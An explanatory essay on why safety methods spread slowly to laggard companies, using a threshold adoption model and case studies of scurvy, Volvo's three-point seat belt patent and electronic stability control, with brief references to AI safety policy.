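# How safety techniques spread to laggard developers across an industry

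## What decides whether a company adopts a rival's safety method

Companies that make hazardous products also invent ways to make them safer. A carmaker might design a better seat belt, or a chemical company might work out a procedure for finding dangerous faults in a plant before anyone builds it. Such a method usually starts inside one company and protects the public only as far as other companies adopt it. Researchers call the spread of a new product or practice through a population its diffusion. The economists Hall and Khan (2003) argue in *Adoption of New Technology* that diffusion, rather than invention, ultimately determines the pace of economic growth, because a new technology may contribute little until many users adopt it. The same is true of safety methods, and the companies slowest to adopt them are often the least careful.

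A method can go unused for decades even when people know about it, have good evidence that it works and need nobody's permission to use it. *Diffusion of Innovations* (Rogers, 1983) gives the example of scurvy, once the worst killer of sailors on long voyages. In 1601 the English captain James Lancaster gave the crew of his largest ship three teaspoonfuls of lemon juice a day, and most of them stayed healthy. On his three smaller ships, where the crews got none, 110 of 278 sailors had died by the halfway point of the voyage. In 1747 the naval physician James Lind compared citrus fruit with five other treatments, and the patients given oranges and lemons recovered within days. The British Navy did not adopt citrus until 1795, and the Board of Trade did not introduce a similar policy for merchant sailors until 1865.

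Part of the delay came from uncertainty about which cure worked. Lind's findings had little impact on British medical opinion, according to the James Lind Library, and Rogers notes that rival cures had their own supporters. This explains the Navy's slowness better than the merchant fleet's. Shipowners could see the Navy's example after 1795, yet Lloyd (1963) finds over 1,000 cases of scurvy in the decade of the Crimean War. Outbreaks also continued after the Navy's order, according to the BBC's *James Lind*, because lemon juice loses its power in storage and boiling destroys its vitamin C. This contradicts Rogers's claim that the order ended the disease at once.

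Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. They think better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers. They call the science of preventing AI-made sexual images of children comparatively mature, but say that protection is held back by limited standardisation and adoption, and by how easily people can remove a system's safeguards.

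A laggard is a company that adopts a safety method late, only in part or never, although competitors already use it. Rogers used the word more narrowly, for the last 16% of adopters, and his scheme left out those who never adopt. The adoption problem is getting every relevant company to use a safety method that already exists, whereas an innovation problem arises when no adequate method exists yet. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to AI companies' safety policies. Research money helps with the innovation problem but may do nothing for the adoption problem. Substantive adoption means using a method so that it changes what the company does, rather than just announcing or documenting it.

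### A threshold model

Suppose a company compares what a rival's method would bring it with what the method would cost. It adopts when

s × H + R > c + f

Here H is the expected harm, in money, that the method prevents, and s is the share of that harm the company would bear, for instance by paying compensation. R is the gain in sales, reputation or avoided penalties. On the other side, c is the cost of using the method and f is the licence fee.

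The share s is usually well below one because much of the damage falls on others. Some falls on customers, who can take their business elsewhere if they know about the risk, and R then reflects their reaction. Some is external harm, meaning damage to people other than the company that caused it and its customers, who have no purchases to withhold.

In an invented example, the method prevents $50m of expected harm, costs $10m to use and carries a $2m licence fee. One company would bear 10% of the harm and another 22%. If there is a safety rating, it is worth $6m in sales to any company that uses the method.

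| Invented example, $m | Company bearing 10% of the harm | Company bearing 22% of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Fee charged, no rating | gains 5, pays 12: does not adopt | gains 11, pays 12: does not adopt |
| Fee waived, no rating | gains 5, pays 10: does not adopt | gains 11, pays 10: adopts |
| Fee charged, rating | gains 11, pays 12: does not adopt | gains 17, pays 12: adopts |
| Fee waived, rating | gains 11, pays 10: adopts | gains 17, pays 10: adopts |

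Without a rating, a company will pay the fee and adopt the method only if it bears more than 24% of the harm, or more than 20% if the method is free. Giving the method away therefore changes the decision only for companies that bear between 20% and 24%. The company that bears 10% needs the rating as well as free access.

The public's calculation is different because the fee only moves money from one company to another. Society pays $10m to avoid $50m of damage, so it would want both companies to use the method from the start. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) makes the general point that AI companies systematically invest too little in preparing in case prevention fails, because the benefits are diffuse and the costs are concentrated.

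A company's size also matters, because much of c is a fixed cost, while the harm a company can prevent grows with its output. If a smaller company would prevent only $20m of harm by using the same method, it would have to bear more than half of that harm itself before a free licence was worth taking up. The public would still gain $10m if the company adopted the method.

Using a method also tends to cost more than it appears to from outside. In *Innovation and Diffusion*, Hall (2004) stresses that users of a new technology need training, equipment and reorganisation. She cites an estimate by Erik Brynjolfsson that the full cost of a new computer system based on networked PCs is about ten times the cost of the hardware. Factories in the United States took some forty years to switch to electric power, partly because they had to change their layout and reassign tasks. If safety methods are similar,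 the licence fee is a small part of the cost of adopting one, and a free licence removes only that part.

Part of c depends on what competitors do. A company that spends months on safety tests may lose sales to a rival that skips them. OpenAI has argued that AI developers are more likely to take appropriate precautions if they are confident that their competitors will do the same. Suppose $4m of the $10m in the example is sales lost to less careful rivals. If every rival adopted the method, the cost would drop to $6m and the share a company must bear would drop from 20% to 12%. The company at 10% would still not adopt it.

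Companies may not really decide this way. Sociologists raised a similar objection to the economist Zvi Griliches, who in 1957 explained the spread of hybrid corn among American farmers mainly by its profitability. They pointed to farmers' existing practices and beliefs, and to whom they talked to. Griliches answered that these factors shouldn't be contrasted with profitability, because they affect how profitable an innovation is and how profitable it seems. Hall judges that both kinds of factor probably mattered, although economic ones alone explained the differences between states fairly well. But if we follow Griliches and count habit and distrust as a higher c, the formula can fit any decision after the fact, so it explains something only when someone has measured its terms separately.

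### Why uptake follows an S-curve

The number of users of a successful innovation typically follows an S-shaped curve over time, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. In Hall's example, electric motors supplied about 4% of horsepower in American manufacturing in 1898 and levelled off at around 90% some forty years later. Two competing explanations for this pattern lead to different advice about laggards.

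In one model of adoption, people hear of an innovation from those who already use it, much as they catch a disease. If P is the share of companies using a method, the chance that a random meeting brings together a user and a non-user is proportional to P × (1 − P). This product is 0.09 when a tenth of companies have adopted the method, 0.25 when half have, and 0.09 again at nine tenths, so growth is fastest in the middle. It is slower early on because there are few users to learn from, and slower later because few companies are left to tell. Rogers thinks adoption takes off somewhere between 10% and 25%, after which the spread is probably impossible to stop. The economist Edwin Mansfield used the same reasoning in the 1960s to explain how new industrial equipment spread from firm to firm.

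The economic historian David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, sets out a rival account in which everyone is fully informed from the start. He developed it while studying the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn grain harvester, in the American Midwest before the Civil War. A reaper was a fixed expense that saved more labour on larger farms, so it paid only above a certain acreage, and farmers with more land under grain bought first. Others followed once the reaper had improved and become cheap enough relative to hired labour to pay on smaller farms.

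In David's notation, if z* is the break-even size and F(z*) is the share of farms below it, the share that adopts is 1 − F(z*). If most farms are mid-sized and z* falls steadily, a few large farms adopt first, then the many mid-sized ones, then the few small ones, and total adoption again follows an S-curve. A safety method whose cost is falling spreads the same way, but with the share of harm a company bears in place of acreage, so the companies that stand to lose most from an accident adopt first.

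David points out that both accounts can produce exactly the same curve, so its shape alone cannot show which is at work. The difference matters for policy. If laggards lack information, demonstrations, conferences and published guides should persuade them to adopt the method. But David's model allows for "rational non-adopters", who know all about the innovation and decline it because it is not worthwhile in their circumstances. The company bearing 10% of the harm is one of these, so more information will not persuade it to adopt the method unless its costs or rewards change.

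The threshold account is also more worrying for safety, because adoption may level off before it reaches 100%. A ceiling of 90% did no harm with electric motors, since other engines were presumably better for some specialised uses. With a safety method, the companies that still haven't adopted it when the curve flattens are those that face the highest costs or bear the smallest share of the harm they cause. Companies in the second group pass most of that harm on to other people.

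A company may also wait even after the method has become profitable. Hall describes the choice as between adopting now and deferring, because the adopter pays most of the cost upfront and cannot recover it. Uncertainty about the benefits makes waiting more attractive, and so does a falling price. When the price is falling, David's rule is to adopt once the benefit from one more period of use exceeds the interest saved by waiting plus the expected drop in price. Suppose, again with invented figures, that equipment costs $10m, interest is 5% a year and the price is falling by $1m a year. Waiting a year then saves $1.5m, so a company that would gain $1.2m from the equipment in that year does better to wait, regardless of how the delay affects others.

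The S-curve also makes adoption look more permanent than it is for some safety methods. Companies rarely abandon equipment they have paid for, Hall observes, but practices come and go more easily. Much of their cost is staff time, and it is often hard to tell whether they were an improvement. Unlike a seat belt bolted into a car, a review procedure can lapse when the manager who believed in it leaves.

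### Channels from one company to the next

If thresholds matter, each way of spreading a safety method works by changing one of the factors the company weighs or by giving it new information.

- A free licence removes f, as when Volvo opened its patent on the three-point seat belt to other carmakers.
- A supplier that sells the method as a finished part or service can spread the development cost over many customers and so lower c for each of them.
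- A rating shows buyers which companies use the method, which raises R.
- A trade association can ask its members to use the method and put a reluctant company's standing among its peers at risk.
- Professional and standards bodies teach the method and write it into agreed technical rules, which lowers c for newcomers and gives laws and contracts something to refer to.
- A gatekeeper, meaning a company or body that others depend on, can make the method a condition of access, so that going without costs a company its customers.
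- A mandate, which is a legal requirement to use a method or reach a level of safety, puts a penalty on refusal, and the penalty avoided counts towards R.
- Liability makes a company pay for damage it does to others and so raises s.

These differ a good deal in how much they can affect a company's decision. In the example, waiving the fee is worth $2m to an adopter and can never be worth more. A fine has no such limit, but it works only if it is enforced. With the fee waived, the company at 10% is still $5m short, and a $20m fine closes that gap only if the chance of being caught is better than one in four.

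### When buyers cannot see the method

Detection is as much a problem for buyers as for regulators. Rogers lists five attributes that affect how fast people adopt an innovation. One is observability, the degree to which others can see the innovation's results, and he holds that more observable innovations spread faster. However, he cites a review of 75 studies that found stronger support for three of the other attributes: relative advantage, compatibility and complexity. Hall describes a study which found that televisions and similar goods spread faster across Europe than household appliances did, perhaps because visitors notice them, but the researchers could not control for price.

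Visibility also matters for safety methods in particular, because the $6m that a rating brings in depends on buyers knowing which companies have the method. If the rating reaches only half of the buyers and is worth $3m, the company at 10% gains $8m from adopting. That is less than the $10m cost, so it doesn't adopt even with the fee waived.

The incentive to adopt the method weakens if a company can claim to use it without doing so. If buyers believe whatever companies tell them, a company earns the same $6m whether it does the work or only announces it. It then adopts the method only if the losses it avoids, s × H, exceed the cost, c. The company at 22% still adopts, since it spends $10m to avoid $11m of its own losses. The company at 10% announces the method but doesn't adopt it.

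Car buyers can see whether a car has seat belts, but they cannot see whether a chemical company examined its plant design for faults or whether an AI developer ran the tests described in its safety policy. Stelling and colleagues caution that such written commitments may not reflect what the company does. To find out, an outsider needs an inspector or access to the company's records.

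## The three-point seat belt and Volvo's free patent

The seat belt in almost every modern car runs from near the shoulder down to a buckle beside the hip and then across the lap. Nils Bohlin, an engineer at the Swedish carmaker Volvo, designed it in 1958. American carmakers installed a different kind of belt until US rules excluded it in 1973, and German cars of the 1960s came with belts only as an optional extra. This history casts some doubt on the popular account that Bohlin's design spread around the world because Volvo let every other carmaker use the patent for free. If Volvo did so, the licence fee in the threshold model was zero and rivals had one less reason to wait.

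### Belts before Bohlin

The American carmaker Nash offered factory-fitted lap belts in 1949, and Ford and Chrysler sold them as an option on some of their 1956 models. Few buyers were interested. A 1978 report for NHTSA, the US road safety agency, lists the obstacles in 1955 as poor design, high cost, installation problems, and the lack of a sales effort or an information campaign. Consumer Reports found in 1956 that many of the belts on sale failed basic tests of safety and durability.

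According to the Swedish state power company Vattenfall, carmakers also showed little interest in seat belts because they thought belts would frighten motorists into believing that car travel was dangerous. Vattenfall had about 1,500 vehicles in the mid-1950s and a growing number of staff injured on the road, and it had asked its suppliers to fit belts. It then had two of its engineers design one, which they tested by dropping cars with dummies inside from a crane. A supplier called Lindblads Autoservice obtained a licence to manufacture the belt, according to Autoliv's *Did you know that.....one of the pioneers in seatbelts*.

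Vattenfall's belt ran diagonally across the chest, while most American belts crossed only the lap. In a frontal crash, a person in a lap belt folds forward over it, so the head can still hit the dashboard and the belt can injure the abdomen. With only a diagonal belt, the hips can slide forward underneath. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, an evaluation for NHTSA, estimates that lap belts reduce deaths among people in the front seats of cars by 27% and three-point belts by 45%.

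### How Bohlin's belt works

Others had already tried to restrain the chest and hips together. The Americans Roger Griswold and Hugh DeHaven applied for a patent on a combined shoulder and lap belt in 1951 and received it in 1955. Bohlin, who had designed ejection seats for the aircraft maker Saab, thought the existing combined belts had two faults. In his US patent, *Safety belt*, he explains that they passed much of the load to the backrest, which could bend forward or pull the seat loose even at low speed, and that they pressed down on the wearer's spine.

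His solution was to attach the belt to the car instead of the seat. One anchor is on the car's body, behind the shoulder and roughly level with it, and the other two are on the floor on either side of the seat. A continuous strap runs from the shoulder anchor across the chest to the opposite hip, slides through a hoop on the buckle, and crosses back over the hips to the floor anchor on the other side. The two parts of the strap form a V pointing at the floor. In a crash they pull against the car and press on the ribcage and pelvis, which withstand force better than the abdomen. Because the buckle is beside the hip, the wearer can fasten it with one hand.

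Volvo applied for a Swedish patent on 29 August 1958. According to the Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention*, the country's patent office was unsure whether the design was new, since another type of three-point belt existed. The US patent, granted on 10 July 1962, cites six earlier American patents, including Griswold's. Even Volvo has described the belt as a demonstration of good geometry "rather than a cutting-edge innovation". Rivals that wanted a belt to hold both the chest and the hips had other designs to choose from, so permission to use Bohlin's helped them only to the extent that it was better than those alternatives.

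On 13 August 1959 Volvo delivered the first car with the new belt as standard, a PV544, to a dealer in the Swedish town of Kristianstad. The company fitted the belt to two models for the Nordic market. Volvo Cars' *3-point safety belt from Volvo* acknowledges that customers resisted at first, partly because they had found earlier belts awkward. Volvo extended the belt to the United States and its other markets in 1963, after it outperformed the other available types in tests.

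### How and when Volvo opened the patent

Most of the evidence that Volvo gave the patent away comes from Volvo itself, decades later. In one anniversary account, the company says it "immediately" made the patent available to all carmakers. Another, Volvo Cars' *Volvo's three-point safety belt turns 50*, calls it an "open patent" that anyone could use for free. Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin*, a biography from an American programme that promotes invention, dates the decision later, to around 1963. That date is plausible at least for the United States, where Volvo had no patent until July 1962.

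In a popular quotation, Volvo supposedly explains that the belt "had more value as a free life-saving tool" than as a source of profit. The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction traced the quotation to a 2013 British article. The oldest account of the patent's release that the site cites is Volvo's 2009 anniversary statement. Neither mentions a licence, a letter to competitors or an announcement from the time. *Car and Driver*, which the site also quotes, wrote in 2019 that Volvo would neither charge royalties nor enforce the patent. That describes a promise not to sue, which a cautious rival might have trusted less than a signed licence.

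Volvo probably did let other carmakers use the design for free, since none of the accounts mentions a competitor that paid for it or was sued by Volvo. The effect of sharing it is much more doubtful, and Volvo's own statements conflict. Volvo Cars' *Debunking 7 myths around safety belts* says the belt was "very soon" in virtually every car worldwide. The company's fiftieth-anniversary account acknowledges that there was no immediate breakthrough, and that most customers and the rest of the industry took another few years to recognise what the belt could do.

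### When other carmakers followed

More than three-quarters of new cars in Sweden had seat belts by 1961, according to *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, a history from the German patent office (DPMA), but that figure covers belts of every kind. Vattenfall maintains that its diagonal belt remained the standard in Sweden and several other European countries until the mid-1960s. If that is right, most of the early Swedish belts were not based on Bohlin's patent, and a simpler belt from a licensed supplier spread faster than the better one Volvo offered free.

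Carmakers in the United States added seat belts when laws required them. Wisconsin required lap belts in the front of new cars in 1961, and New York required anchorages so that owners could install their own. About half of the states had such laws by 1964. The dates below come mainly from Kahane.

| Date | Cars | Belts at the outer front seats | Legal pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Volvo, Nordic countries | Three-point | None known |
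| 1963 | Volvo, United States | Three-point | State laws on lap belts or anchorages |
| 1964–65 | American makers | Lap only | Laws in about half of the states |
| 1968 | Volkswagen and apparently Audi, BMW and Mercedes, United States | Three-point | Federal rule, which separate belts could also meet |
| 1968 | American and apparently Japanese makers, United States | Separate lap and shoulder belts | The same federal rule |
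| Model year 1974 | All cars sold in the United States, except those with automatic belts | Three-point | Federal rule requiring one-piece belts |
| January 1974 | All new cars in Germany | Belts of some kind | German rule requiring belts |

The federal rule that took effect in January 1968 required lap belts at every seat in a passenger car. It required shoulder belts only at the outer front seats, and only if a dummy wearing a lap belt could touch the frame above the windscreen. Most new cars got shoulder belts as a result, but the American makers supplied them as a second strap with its own fastening. If Volvo's belt was free to use, the American makers can't have chosen the separate strap to avoid a licence fee.

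The shoulder belt was uncomfortable and inconvenient, and Kahane reports that only about 15–25% of people who buckled their lap belt also fastened it. *Lap-Shoulder Restraint Effectiveness in The United States* (1971) reports just 160 cases in General Motors' collision files in which someone had worn both. Those cases were favourable evidence for the belts, since 99% of the wearers had minor injuries or none, although 60% of the vehicles had heavy damage.

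Regulators tightened the rule twice. From January 1972 every car needed shoulder belts at the outer front seats, along with retractors and a buzzer that sounded when the lap belts there were unbuckled. Carmakers could still supply the lap and shoulder belts separately. From September 1973 the two had to form a single unit, and the car could not start until the people in the outer front seats had buckled up. The government dropped this ignition lock after about fourteen months but kept the one-piece belt.

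Volvo gives much of the credit for the belt's acceptance to a study that Bohlin presented at an American conference in 1967. The study covered all 28,000 collisions involving Volvos in Sweden over one year and found that belts reduced injuries by about 50–60%. Lemelson-MIT credits it with helping to inspire the US requirement for three-point belts. The dates do not fit the first federal rule, which regulators proposed in December 1966 and finalized in February 1967, and that rule did not require three-point belts. The study may have influenced the later amendments, but Kahane attributes the 1973 change to the very low use of separate shoulder belts and the continuing low use of lap belts.

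Volvo's figures may also have been too favourable. Early studies generally compared injury rates among belted and unbelted people. Kahane explains that this exaggerates the benefit because people who buckle up tend to drive more carefully and have milder crashes, and because some uninjured people falsely say they wore a belt.

Later researchers dealt with the first problem by comparing two people in the same car. In fatal crashes from 1977 to 1985 in which neither the driver nor the front passenger wore a belt, 16,503 drivers and 16,786 passengers died, a ratio of 0.98. When only the driver wore a three-point belt, 288 drivers and 589 passengers died, a ratio of 0.49. The belt therefore halved the driver's risk of death relative to the unbelted passenger's. Kahane's estimate of 45% for cars rests on several such comparisons. For light trucks and vans, where belts prevent more people from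 being thrown out, the figure is 60%.

Germany is a useful comparison with the United States because the same carmakers sold in both countries. A German road safety conference concluded in 1961 that general use of belts could cut deaths and injuries by 50–60%, according to *Der Sicherheitsgurt*, a history from the German Road Safety Council. The conference asked manufacturers to prepare their cars for belts. But buyers of German models in the 1960s had to order belts as an extra, and Germany did not require them in new cars until January 1974. By then Volkswagen had been fitting three-point belts as standard in the United States for about five years. Bohlin's design was free and the evidence for belts was public in both countries, so the most obvious difference is that America had a belt rule.

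### From fitting to wearing

Seat belts protect only the people who wear them. An NHTSA survey of 19 American cities found that 19% of drivers wore belts in 1976 and only 11% between 1979 and 1982, several years after one-piece belts became compulsory in new cars. Low use also helps explain why carmakers were slow to adopt better belts, because customers who don't wear belts have little reason to pay for better ones.

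Part of the problem was discomfort, which Bohlin's patent did little to solve. It describes a strap that the wearer adjusts by hand, like the static belts common in German cars of the 1960s. Those belts trailed on the floor when not in use. Drivers often wore them too loose, and a tight one made it hard to reach some controls or turn round when reversing. An automatic belt, with a retractor that rolled it up and locked in a crash, was available from 1962, but only about one car in five on German roads had one by 1975. Kahane regards the locking retractor as the most important advance in making three-point belts acceptable to the public. Carmakers therefore needed more than Volvo's free design to offer a belt that people would wear.

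Most of the remaining increase in belt use came from laws requiring people to wear them. New York's, the first in the United States, took effect in December 1984, and by 1987 there were laws in 29 states. Belt use among drivers in the 19 cities rose from 14% in 1984 to 42% in 1987. It reached 86% in 2012, although that figure comes from a national survey that also counted front-seat passengers. The sharpest increase came as the laws took effect, but they were not the only cause. Government, carmakers and safety groups were also campaigning for belts, and use continued to rise for two decades after most states had passed their laws.

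Germany's experience suggests that enforcing a seat-belt law matters as much as passing it. In January 1976 the government required drivers and front-seat passengers to wear belts but set no penalty, preferring to rely on people's good sense. By 1982 about 60% wore belts, and only 48% did in towns. The transport minister, Werner Dollinger, at first opposed a fine. He changed his mind after sitting, belted, through a crash test at 15 km/h in which the unbelted dummy beside him flew into the windscreen. From August 1984 drivers without a belt had to pay 40 marks, and DPMA reports that belt use rose to over 90%. A publicity campaign in 1983 and 1984 may have contributed to the rise, but years of earlier campaigning had achieved much less.

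Estimates of lives saved follow the same pattern. Kahane's summary paper, also titled *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, estimates that all vehicle safety technologies together saved 4,835 lives in the United States in 1984 and 11,292 in 1988, and attributes the jump to the wearing laws. It credits seat belts of all types with saving 329,715 lives from 1960 to 2012. Volvo's worldwide figure of more than a million is its own estimate, and the company notes that no coordinated global statistics exist. Neither number measures the effect of the free patent, which depends on how many cars would have lacked three-point belts if Volvo had charged for them.

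### What the free patent could change

Volvo could spare competitors a fee and the risk of a lawsuit by waiving its rights, but they still had to buy the belts, strengthen the car where the anchors went and sell the result to customers who mostly didn't want it. A free licence also couldn't remove the fear that belts would make cars look dangerous. Vattenfall's suppliers had raised that objection before Bohlin designed the belt that Volvo patented.

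The waiver may have mattered more once governments began to require belts. American patents then lasted 17 years from the date of grant, so Bohlin's was in force until 1979. From 1973, US law required almost every carmaker to fit one-piece belts, and royalties on the patent could have made the rule more expensive and given its opponents a better argument. Free access would have removed that problem, although there is no record of how much it influenced regulators or carmakers.

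Without a requirement, free access to the patent did little to spread three-point belts to rear seats. Kahane finds that Volvo made them standard at the outer rear seats in model year 1971 and Mercedes did so in 1974, but no high-selling model had them until the Honda Accord of 1982. In model year 1987, more than 90% of new cars and light trucks in the United States still had only lap belts at those seats, even though the patent had expired eight years earlier and every carmaker was already installing three-point belts in the front. Rear lap belts did not reduce deaths among rear passengers in frontal car crashes, because the abdominal injuries they caused cancelled out the benefit. Most new cars did not have three-point belts in the back until a year or two before a federal rule made them compulsory in December 1989.

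## Stability control and automatic braking in cars

Electronic stability control, which helps to stop a car from skidding, spread mainly through companies that sell parts to carmakers. These suppliers earn more with every carmaker that adopts their product, whereas Volvo earned nothing when a competitor copied its seat belt. The system first went on sale in 1995. By 2020 it was in 82% of new vehicles worldwide, according to Bosch, the German supplier that developed it with Mercedes-Benz.

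### One supplier and many carmakers

A car skids when the tyres at one end lose their grip. The car spins if the rear tyres slide, and runs wide, towards the outside of the bend, if the front tyres do. In a stability control system, one sensor measures how far the driver has turned the steering wheel, another measures how quickly the car is rotating, and a computer constantly compares the two. When they don't match, the computer brakes a single wheel to bring the car back onto the driver's course, usually the outer front wheel if the car is spinning and the inner rear wheel if it is running wide. It may also reduce engine power. The system cannot create grip, so a car going much too fast for a bend will still leave the road.

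Bosch launched antilock brakes in 1978 and in 1984 set up a team to build a stability system on top of them. According to Bosch's company timeline, *Staying on track*, Bosch and Mercedes's parent company, Daimler-Benz, began a joint project in 1992 and agreed to have a system ready for production in 36 months. Mercedes introduced it in the S-Class, its large luxury car, and made it standard only with the 12-cylinder engine.

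Stability control might have remained a luxury for longer if a journalist hadn't rolled Mercedes's new small car, the A-Class, in 1997 during a test that imitates swerving around an elk. The European Patent Office's *Anton van Zanten*, a profile of the engineer who led Bosch's team, reports that Mercedes recalled 130,000 cars to add stability control, and that the press coverage helped the system become an industry standard. The A-Class cost less than a Volkswagen Golf, so the recall also showed that stability control could go into a cheap car. By 1998 Ford and Volkswagen were trying to get it into their own lower-priced models, according to Safety Research & Strategies (2004), an American vehicle-safety research firm.

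Bosch could spread its development costs over many customers. General Motors, for example, put a Bosch system in a mid-sized Oldsmobile in 1999, while other suppliers developed competing systems for Ford and Toyota. In 1998 Bosch began making the rotation sensor as a micromechanical part, which made the system smaller, more reliable and cheaper. Bosch had delivered 10 million systems by 2003 and 52 million by 2010. In the threshold model, suppliers steadily lowered c, the cost of using the method.

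Suppliers also tried to raise demand. Some carmakers were still lukewarm about stability control in 2004, and Safety Research & Strategies reports that suppliers had started urging drivers to ask for it. The suppliers complained that carmakers sold it only in expensive packages with luxury extras. But they had to be tactful, because the carmakers were their customers and did not want advertising that drew attention to how easily some of their vehicles rolled over.

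### How many deaths it prevents

NHTSA (2013) puts the reduction in fatal single-vehicle crashes at 55% for passenger cars and 50% for light trucks and vans, a category that includes SUVs and pickups. The figures leave out crashes in which the vehicle first hit a pedestrian, a cyclist or an animal.

Researchers rarely know how far cars with and without stability control have travelled, so they use a second type of crash to compare the two groups' exposure to traffic. Suppose, with invented figures, that cars with stability control had 100 rollovers and were hit from behind 400 times, while similar cars without it had 200 rollovers and were also hit from behind 400 times. Skidding has little to do with being hit from behind, so the equal numbers suggest that both groups had about the same exposure. The ratio (100/400) ÷ (200/400) is 0.5, which implies that stability control halved the risk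 of a rollover.

NHTSA also uses its percentages to calculate lives saved. In 2011, 519 people died in single-vehicle crashes in passenger cars that had stability control as standard. If the system prevents 55% of such deaths, about 1,153 people would have died without it, so it saved 634. Including light trucks and vans, the total is 1,045.

These numbers may be too high. In *The effects of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) on fatal crash rates*, af Wåhlberg and Dorn (2023) compared American crash trends from 1991 to 2021 with what earlier estimates predicted. They detected no effect on single-vehicle crashes, and the effect on rollovers was at most two-thirds of previous estimates. They suspect that safer drivers were more likely to buy the system early, much as careful drivers were more likely to wear seat belts, and that some drivers take more risks once they have it. Their *Meta-analysis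 of the safety effect of electronic stability control* (2024) reviewed the earlier studies and found reductions of 38% to 75% in the main target crashes, but the studies' methods varied too much to show what caused the differences.

National trends have their own problem, since other changes on American roads over thirty years could hide an effect. NHTSA's comparison also avoids part of the selection problem, because it uses only models that went straight from not offering the system to having it as standard. Swedish evidence supports a large effect too. *Managing Traffic Safety*, a doctoral thesis (Lie, 2012), reports 74% fewer fatal loss-of-control crashes in cars with stability control. However, only nine such crashes involved cars with the system, and Lie worked for the Swedish road agency that was promoting it. Stability control probably prevents many deaths, but the 50–55% estimate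 is less certain than its wide use suggests.

### Sweden's campaign and the American rule

Stability control became standard on nearly all new cars in Sweden without a law requiring it. Only 15% of new cars had it in 2003. A campaign to promote it began in the middle of that year, and the share rose to over 90% within 48 months and about 98% by late 2008.

A Swedish study in 2003 found that cars with stability control were 22% less likely to crash, with larger reductions on wet and snowy roads, according to the European Commission. The Swedish Road Administration then recommended that buyers choose cars with it. Sixteen months later, 58% of new cars had it, and the share reached 69% in December 2004 after the agency issued a stronger recommendation.

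Fleet buyers were an important target because they buy many cars at once and are responsible for their employees' safety. Claes Tingvall, the agency's director of traffic safety, said in 2005 that companies would now face criticism if they left stability control out (Mathioudakis, *Control order*, 2005). In the European Transport Safety Council's *Boost the market for safer cars across the EU* (2009), Tingvall says the agency set an example by demanding the highest level of safety in the cars it bought and rented, and that the government later told all public bodies to do the same. Insurers, car companies and the press also helped. All this raised R, a carmaker's gain in sales from adopting the method, and a carmaker that left it out stood to lose a large customer.

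Tingvall preferred this approach because he thought regulation was too slow and could take a decade. Regulation in Europe did prove slow. The European Parliament voted for a mandate in March 2009, but it did not cover all new cars until November 2014, more than eleven years after the Swedish campaign started.

Stability control was also becoming more common elsewhere in Europe, so Sweden's campaign does not explain the whole increase. In Britain, the share of new cars with the system rose from 20% in 2003, slightly higher than Sweden's, to only 48% in 2007, according to RoadSafe's *ESC fitment rates rise ahead of 2011 deadline* (2009). The campaign probably accounts for much of the gap that had opened by 2007. Swedes had more reason to want the system because of their winters, and they bought larger cars, many of them from Volvo and Saab, but both were already true in 2003, when Sweden was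 behind.

American passenger cars followed a different path.

| Model year | Passenger cars with stability control, US | Light trucks and vans with stability control, US |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14% | 22% |
| 2006 | 20% | 34% |
| 2007 | 22% | 53% |
| 2008 | 25% | 69% |
| 2009 | 47% | 85% |
| 2010 | 76% | 87% |
| 2011 | 92% | 94% |

By 2007, NHTSA had proposed making stability control mandatory, and every new car and light truck had to comply from September 2011. According to NHTSA, the share of passenger cars with the system rose by 11 percentage points in the three years to 2008 and by 67 points in the next three, as carmakers prepared for the deadline. Falling prices may have helped, but prices had also been falling before 2008.

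Light trucks were ahead of cars throughout, and more than two-thirds of them had stability control by 2008. One likely reason is that tall vehicles roll over more easily, so they benefit more from the system. The Dutch road safety institute SWOV estimates that it reduces the risk of a fatal single-vehicle crash by 50–70% for SUVs and 30–50% for ordinary cars, although NHTSA's estimate is slightly lower for light trucks than for cars. SUVs also tend to be more expensive, which makes the cost of the system easier to absorb.

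Some of the most dangerous vehicles were late to get stability control. Fifteen-passenger vans have a high risk of rolling over, and federal safety officials had been concerned about them since 2001. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, urged carmakers to add stability control. Ford, the largest seller of these vans, responded with extra warnings and said it would not offer the system until 2006. Passengers seldom choose the van they ride in, so they have little influence on what the manufacturer sells.

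Regulators also had reason to be cautious. NHTSA and other safety organisations had strongly recommended antilock brakes, which performed well on test tracks. Later studies found that cars with them did not crash less, and under some conditions had more single-vehicle crashes. Drivers often pumped the pedal when they should have held it down, and Safety Research & Strategies thinks cheap, poorly performing versions were also partly to blame. In 2004, leading suppliers of stability control worried that the same thing would happen to their product.

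### Why cheap cars came last

A stability system costs about as much in a small car as in a large one, so it adds proportionally more to the price of the small one. In the first half of 2008, 44% of all new cars in Britain lacked the system. RoadSafe reports that the share was 86% among superminis, the class that includes the Ford Fiesta and makes up a third of the British market, and 89% among the even smaller city cars. Manufacturers did not offer it at all on many of these models.

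Offering stability control as an extra made little difference. When Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, criticised Kia for selling too many cars without it, the company replied that people didn't want it, since only 2% of its buyers ordered it. *Shamed*, an article in the British car magazine What Car?, reports that Euro NCAP thought the option's high price was putting buyers off. Low sales of an expensive extra are weak evidence that people would reject it as a standard feature. American market research found that buyers ranked the system highly once someone had explained it to them, and most Swedish buyers chose it after the campaign.

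Cost was probably a smaller obstacle than carmakers suggested. Tingvall argued that most of the cost was in development, which companies had already paid for by offering the system on other models. A more practical obstacle was that stability control depends on suitable antilock brakes, so carmakers that removed them from cheap models to save money would have to make bigger changes to add stability control later.

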